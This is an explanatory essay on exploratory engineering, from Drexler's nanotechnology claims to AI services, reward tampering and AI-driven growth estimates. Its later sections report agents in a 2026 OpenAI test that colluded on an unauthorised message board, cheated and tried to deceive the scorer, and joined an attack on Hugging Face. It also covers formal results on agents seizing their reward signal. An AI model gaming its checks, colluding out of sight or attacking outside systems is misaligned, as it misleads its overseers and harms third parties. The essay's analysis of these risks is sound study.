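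Drexler replied that Hanson was extrapolating from a marketing label. Most work funded as "nanotechnology" was materials science, while chemists and biologists had gone from building precise structures of hundreds of atoms to structures of many millions. Hanson's percentages were guesses, since nobody knows how long the path is. Drexler also said that he had described the potential for fast progress, not predicted it, but *Engines of Creation* predicted assemblers within 30 years, according to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* adds that Drexler came last when someone scored the 30-year predictions seven futurists made in 1995. He had expected that by 2026 there would be complete assemblers and a substantial part of the economy would be outside the solar system.

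Supporters blame the delay partly on a lack of funding. Rintamaki writes that US nanotechnology funding went almost entirely to small-scale chemistry of the kind Smalley favoured, and that nobody funded the roadmap Drexler helped to produce in 2007. Jones, who sat on funding panels, said instead that few scientists applied for grants to pursue Drexler's idea, because few thought it had any chance of working. Asked to referee a $50 million programme, Jones would have rejected it but given $2 million for two years of preliminary studies.

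### The 2006 review

Both Drexler and his critics have cited the National Research Council's review as support. Congress had asked for a study of "molecular self-assembly". The House version of the bill had said "molecular manufacturing", and according to Drexler, a nanotechnology business association lobbied for the change. The review committee held a workshop in February 2005 and decided to consider the broader subject anyway.

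The committee found the ideas hard to evaluate because many of the key concepts had not been demonstrated in experiments. The technical arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, but they concerned devices that nobody could yet make. The committee therefore classed the work as "visionary engineering analysis", along with Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets and present-day studies of space elevators, rather than as conventional science or engineering. It added that showing a structure would be stable does not show how to build it.

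The committee concluded that the range of reactions such factories could eventually perform, their error rates, their speed and their energy efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time." It said the same of the best research paths to systems far more capable than biological ones. The uncertainty about error rates matters because even rare errors add up. If an arm of 4 million atoms takes one step per atom and one step in a million goes wrong, the average arm has four faults and only about 2 percent have none. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations that link to the abstract models.

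Drexler (2010), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, summarised the review in three points: the analysis rested on accepted science and addressed the major technical questions; only experiments could settle those questions; and research in this direction deserved support. The New Atlantis thought this a fair summary, and Drexler's post also quoted the paragraph about prediction and admitted that the review's tone was sceptical. Still, his summary is more favourable than the review. The committee said that proponents had provided arguments for high speed, low error rates and near-perfect efficiency, but not that the arguments were sound. Drexler also read the recommendation as a call for research explicitly directed at building the technology, whereas the committee tied funding to what investigators could demonstrate.

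A lower bound doesn't have to predict how well the best future factory will perform, but the committee did not endorse Drexler's lower bounds either. It left the main figures in *Nanosystems* as calculations that still needed to be tested.

### What experimenters have done

In 1990, Don Eigler's team at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel cooled to 4 kelvin. The atoms were weakly attached and would not have stayed in place at room temperature. In 2003, a Japanese group came closer to mechanosynthesis by using the tip of an atomic force microscope to pick silicon atoms out of a surface and put them back at 78 kelvin. Rintamaki considers the paper reporting this work arguably one of the most important in the field, because it showed that Drexler's version of mechanosynthesis was possible. In 2004, another group placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a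 silicon crystal.

Rintamaki divides the path to a molecular factory into five milestones: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and a first object large enough to see. He found that experimenters had clearly reached only the first. Mechanosynthesised motors did not exist, and experiments aimed at Drexler's proposals were rare. He judged that the mathematics of *Nanosystems* works well enough to be interesting, even if the machines would be slower or weaker than the book suggests. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) also describes the field as at an early stage.

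Work on soft materials has gone much further. In 2006, a paper in *Nature* introduced DNA origami, which folds DNA into designed shapes, and researchers could soon make precise structures hundreds of nanometres across. Proteins, which Drexler had proposed as the starting point in 1981, were harder to design until AI systems such as AlphaFold learned to predict how they fold. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler (2024) argues that deep learning has reopened the route after 40 years of disappointing progress. He concedes that the chain of further developments "remains long", with several generations of materials and devices still to come. Better protein design removes an early obstacle, but Jones doubted a later step, in which soft machines have to make stiff ones.

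### Could any result count against the claim?

No failed experiment can prove that every possible molecular factory would fail, so defenders could always say that a better design exists. Jones complained about this in a discussion with readers, and wrote that people deserve to be taken seriously only if they say what would change their minds.

A specific design can fail, however, sometimes before anyone builds it. In April 1946, a conference at Los Alamos judged that Edward Teller's design for a hydrogen bomb would probably work. Four years later, the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated that it needed far more tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, than Teller had assumed. That design failed, but in 1951 Teller and Ulam found a different one, which the United States tested successfully the next year. The claim that a hydrogen bomb could be built was true, although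 the argument experts accepted for it in 1946 was wrong.

*Nanosystems* can be tested in the same way. If calculations showed that its gears rearrange themselves or that its motor cannot run, those designs would no longer support the claim that molecular factories are possible. The claim would then be unproven, but molecular factories might still be possible.

The lack of an assembler is also evidence, but its weight depends on how hard people have tried to build one. Suppose someone starts out 50 percent confident that assemblers are possible. If they are possible, a serious programme might have had a 60 percent chance of building one by now, and its failure would lower that confidence to about 29 percent. The scattered work that actually took place might have had only a 5 percent chance, in which case its failure should lower confidence only to about 49 percent. The missing assembler is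 therefore strong evidence that Drexler's dates were wrong, but only weak evidence that assemblers are physically impossible.

### Successes, and forgotten failures

The method has worked elsewhere. In October 1945, the writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed in the magazine *Wireless World* that three satellites could relay radio and television around the world. By Newton's laws, a satellite orbiting above the equator about 42,000 km from the Earth's centre circles once a day and so stays above the same point. Three of them, evenly spaced, have a line of sight to every place up to about 72 degrees north or south. Rockets could not yet reach that orbit, but Clarke could calculate the speed they would need and the radio power the stations would use.

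Clarke was right about the capability but wrong about much else. He imagined large stations with crews, but engineers built small satellites with nobody aboard. In a letter to the same magazine earlier that year, he had put such satellites "perhaps half a century ahead". The first one to stay above a fixed point went up 19 years later, in 1964. Clarke's date was too late, whereas Drexler's were too early, so the method's users have erred in both directions on timing.

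Clarke and Tsiolkovsky are famous because engineers later built what they described. People who made equally careful calculations for machines that turned out not to work are mostly forgotten, so a list of well-known successes is weak evidence of how often the method succeeds. The research group Epoch AI concedes this problem in an essay that applies the method to AI. A fair count would have to start with designs chosen before anyone knew how they turned out, and many of those would still be hard to score. Nobody has built a space elevator, for example, which could mean that the idea is unworkable, that it costs too much, or that no one can yet make a long enough cable of the right material.

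## What can the method say about future AI?

People who designed rockets on paper could rely on Newton's laws. No comparably tested laws describe how an AI system will behave, so anyone who applies exploratory engineering to AI cannot rely on tested laws alone. Researchers have used the method to derive the behaviour of idealised agents from their mathematics, to argue that developers could build a certain kind of AI system, and to ask what a large workforce of AIs could build.

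### Deriving behaviour from a formal model

*Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard 2014) starts from AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every possible course of action in every universe a computer could simulate, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It treats simpler universes as more likely, so a universe whose description is ten bits shorter starts with about a thousand times the weight. New observations then change the weights. The calculation is infinite, so no computer could run AIXI, though a rough approximation can play Pac-Man. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore exclude AIXI itself from exploratory engineering and consider finite versions instead.

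In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of AIXI-like agents would take control of the signal that carries their reward. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare these agents to rats that, in 1950s experiments, kept pressing a lever wired to their brains' reward circuits and neglected to eat.

For example, suppose honest work earns 0.6 points per step, while tampering earns nothing for the first five steps and then 1 point per step. Honest work earns more over ten steps (6 points to 5), but tampering earns more over 100 steps (95 points to 60). An agent that maximises its total reward, knows it can tamper and plans at least 13 steps ahead will therefore tamper.

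Hibbard showed in 2012 that an agent can avoid this if it has some prior knowledge of its environment and maximises a utility function instead of a reward signal, with that function defined in terms of the agent's internal model of the world. For example, a cleaning robot that maximises the reading from a dirt sensor could cover the sensor. A robot that maximises the cleanliness of the room in its model gains nothing by doing so, because its model still contains the dirt.

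These arguments rely on mathematics where Drexler's rely on physical law. Their conclusions are certain for any agent that fits the definitions. They concern whole classes of agents, whereas Drexler's existence claims need only one working design. Muehlhauser and Hibbard say that they are extending the concept beyond Drexler's definition and that their models might never lead to useful designs. They hope the models will expose problems early, as Butler Lampson's theoretical models did for computer security in 1973.

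Drexler gives a reason to doubt that these results carry over to trained systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he points out that in reinforcement learning, rewards are signals that a training program uses to shape a system's behaviour. The trained system can work without receiving any reward, so it need not be seeking one. He adds that such a system could still be dangerous. If someone trained one to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts and gave it access to the internet, it might manipulate the news or crash a power grid to profit from falling share prices.

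To apply Ring and Orseau's result to a trained system, someone would have to show that training had made it behave enough like a reward-maximiser. No design margin can cover the difference between a trained network and an AIXI-like agent, because nobody can express that difference as a percentage. The result identifies a danger to test for, but not how often it will occur.

### Superintelligence without a single agent in charge

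In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to the common picture of advanced AI as one agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. These services are many systems that each use limited time and resources to perform tasks for a client, and together they could do anything people want from a superintelligence. In one of his examples, an excellent translation system might need knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives, but its whole task is to turn one piece of text into another.

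Drexler argues that progress doesn't require a self-improving agent either. AI research consists of tasks such as designing networks and running tests. If AI can automate human tasks in general, it can automate these too, creating a service that develops new services. Its products would include agents, but the process would not need an agent to run it.

The limits on each task matter because open-ended goals can make almost any resource useful. Around 1990, Minsky told Drexler that a machine with the goal of playing the best possible chess might try to turn everything it could reach into chess-playing machinery. A system that only has to translate one sentence would waste effort by doing that.

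In 2024, Drexler began a series of essays, *AI Prospects*, that extends the idea to large projects. His synthesis of the series, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, describes a division of labour modelled on human organisations:

- competing AI systems draft plans
- other AI systems criticise them
- people choose among the plans
- specialised systems carry out tasks with fixed budgets
- monitors report problems so that people can revise the plan

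In what Drexler calls "conditional analysis", he assumes a good outcome and works backward to what it would require, without estimating how likely that outcome is. In his view, people who take part in events need to weigh their options and can leave predictions and odds to spectators.

Drexler's forecasts about AI rest on experience of how AI developers and large organisations work, rather than on physical law. This support is weaker because no organisation has had to supervise members far more intelligent than the people in charge. Drexler proposes having AI critics check the AI planners, but this works only if the critics make different mistakes. Suppose five critics each miss 20 percent of bad plans. If their errors are independent, all five will miss about 1 bad plan in 3,000. If 5 percent of bad plans exploit a weakness that all five share, they will all miss about 1 in 20. Drexler asks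 for diverse critics, but *Framework for a Hypercapable World* contains no estimate of how independent their errors would be.

### Objections and replies

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that the 2019 report neglected foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. It takes the report to imply that each task would have a separate model trained from scratch. Four years after the report, Drexler conceded in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that large language model technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, but he thought his abstract model still fitted quite well. His existence claim still holds, since copies of one general model can fill many limited roles. But copies share weaknesses, so independent critics are harder to find.

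People may also build autonomous agents whether or not they need them. An investor might prefer an agent that makes money without supervision, and a company that waits for human approval might lose to one that doesn't. When someone suggested at a 2018 talk that agents might be more useful, Drexler replied that "agents are great" and that the question is what kind and for what scope. He expected military commanders to want AI systems that could carry out tactics at machine speed, but he expected people to keep control of strategy, because it unfolds slowly enough for them to choose among options and leaders do not want to give up their power. That expectation is plausible, but it depends on incentives, and analysing a design cannot show whether it is true.

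*How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, lists questions Drexler has written little about, including when people would want agents, which effects of AI will come first, and how a world with such capabilities might go badly wrong. It also warns that his writing is abstract and dense. Drexler defends the density by arguing that complex ideas lose their qualifications when they spread casually, and critics then rightly reject the simplified version. That justifies careful wording, but it doesn't make up for missing detail. *Nanosystems* contained designs for a motor and a robotic arm that critics could check, but *Framework for a Hypercapable World* has no worked design as detailed as those.

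### The agents that were supposed to work alone

By 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work that Drexler had expected services to do. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that they had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. Researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Companies also ran very large numbers of agents, each with its own assignment, which shows that task-directed systems can be capable and useful.

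In one such run, in July 2026, OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on a very hard cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The agents were supposed to work independently, but about 1,200 found one another on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

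Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Greenblatt (2026) summarised the findings in a post with the same title. The agent that started the message board had concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately. Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat. But they thought the automatic scorer might reject obvious cheating, so they tried to learn how it worked in order to deceive it. Learning how the scorer worked was also the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack.

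This resembles the tampering that Ring and Orseau derived, but it doesn't confirm their result, because the agents were trained language models and nobody has shown that they maximised reward. It still counts against relying on limited tasks alone. In the earlier example, an agent planning ten steps ahead preferred honest work because it earned more reward. If honest work cannot succeed, the same agent does better by tampering. Drexler writes that bounded tasks "don't engender convergent instrumental goals", meaning goals such as gaining resources that help with almost any aim. Yet these agents sought access to outside systems even though their tasks were limited. Some ended their own runs early to gather information for the others.

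The incident does not refute Drexler's existence claim, since one failed arrangement cannot show that every arrangement would fail. This one also lacked a central part of his design, a person choosing among the agents' plans. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents' situation also met most of the five conditions that Drexler listed in 2019 as making collusion easier.

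| Condition that makes collusion easier | The agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Few participants | Not met: about 1,200 took part |
| Partial collusion is enough | Met: most of the agents in the test were not involved |
| Participants are similar | Met: one internal model did most of the work |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Largely met: agents shared their work on the board for days |
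| Participants know that these conditions hold | Partly met: messages told agents what others were doing |

Drexler also claimed that people can "readily" avoid collusion. The incident counts against that, because OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart and failed. Drexler expected unintended and perverse interactions among AI services to be routine, but he also expected developers to learn from them. A safer arrangement could exist without developers adopting it. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so their findings do not show how hard the failure would have been to prevent.

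### What could AI workers build?

Physical law returns to its usual role when the question is what AIs could build, but the answer also depends on assumptions about the AIs. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) responds to forecasts such as Ajeya Cotra's that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI argues that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become, but rarely about how difficult particular technologies are. It proposes three steps:

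1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State assumptions about the AIs, such as their number, speed and physical equipment.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

In *Eternity in six hours*, one of Epoch AI's examples, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) ask whether a civilisation could send self-copying probes to every galaxy it could reach. If it could, the absence of visible aliens becomes more puzzling. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature and to automate any task. Since a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak that makes more acorns, they think a 30-gram self-copying machine is reasonable. Their upper limit is a cautious 1980 design weighing 500 tonnes.

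The energy would come from taking Mercury apart and turning it into solar collectors around the Sun. The work would start with one square kilometre of solar panels, and each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, this would take 31 years, and most of the planet's mass would be removed in the last four. Six hours of the collectors' output could then launch two probes to each of about 760 million galaxies, if the probes used fusion rockets to slow down.

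With the 500-tonne machine, the same launch would take 11,400 years. That is short compared with the age of the galaxy, so it hardly affects the puzzle about aliens. But anyone planning a human project from the calculation would need to know which weight is right.

The 31 years are construction time, and they begin with an automated mine already at work on Mercury. Epoch AI presents the estimate as an argument that humanity could launch such a project "within decades", but Armstrong and Sandberg allow "the next few millennia" for people to develop the necessary AI and self-copying machines. They also say that it is much easier to show that a machine is possible than to estimate "when, how and if" people could build it.

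Binder's example needs less exotic technology. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* estimates how quickly a solar power system could produce enough energy to build another like it, given abundant robot labour. The panels are thin plastic films that robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. The panels last one year instead of 25, because a fast-growing economy would waste energy by making them more durable. With batteries and a 1,000 km power line, the system takes about 10.4 days to produce the energy needed to make it.

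The factories that make the system also take energy to build. The faster the economy grows, the younger its factories are and the less they have produced to justify that energy. Binder's figures give

10.4λ + 154λ² = 1

where λ is the highest possible growth rate per day. The solution is about 0.054, which means doubling every 13 days. Allowing for the time needed to process materials and build factories raises this to 16 days.

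Unlike Drexler's lower bounds, this is an upper bound on growth. An economy powered by the design could not double in less than about 16 days, and it might take much longer. Binder thinks robots and computer chips could limit growth more than energy does, since they need longer supply chains.

The design also allows for "decades of engineering advances". One battery catalyst would have to last a year, but researchers have shown it working only for hundreds of hours. Binder's fallback is to use simpler catalysts, which would lower the battery's efficiency only from about 55 to 50 percent. No one has yet produced the solar cells at scale. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

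### Smarter workers and slow experiments

Nobody knows in detail what a superintelligence would be like, so Epoch AI suggests starting with AIs that are easier to imagine. Suppose a billion AIs each match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Epoch AI argues that if they could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter AIs surely could too.

What expert-level AIs could achieve is a lower bound on what smarter AIs could achieve, provided the smarter AIs can do everything the expert-level ones can and have the same numbers, speed, equipment and freedom to act. But if each smarter AI needs 100 times as much computing power, the same computers can run only 10 million of them. People might also restrict the smarter AIs more if they trust them less. And an AI that could do the work might do something else, as the agents in OpenAI's test did when they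 turned from their tasks to the scorer. If expert-level AIs would fail at something, smarter ones might still succeed. Epoch AI says only that a negative result would help people identify which capabilities they disagree about.

Estimating development time is harder still. A finished design does not show how many earlier versions will fail or how long each test will take. Suppose a technology would take human experts 30 years, 20 of them spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for experiments. AIs that think 100 times as fast would finish the thinking in 0.2 years, but the project would still take 10.2 years. If only 1 of the 30 years were spent waiting, the AIs would finish in about 1.3 years.

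Such delays can come from testing. To find out whether Binder's catalyst lasts a year outdoors, someone may have to run it for a year. A billion AIs could test thousands of versions at once, but if all of them failed, an improved batch would need another year. Tests that age the material artificially could be much faster, though someone would first have to check that their results match those of the slow tests.

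Epoch AI cites Tsiolkovsky and Clarke to defend its proposal against the objection that the future is too uncertain. It adds that the task is more about showing a plausible engineering pathway than "saying when exactly it'll exist". This supports looking for a pathway, but the third step can also involve estimating development time. That estimate would require evidence about how long similar experiments have taken and how often they failed, as well as a sound design.
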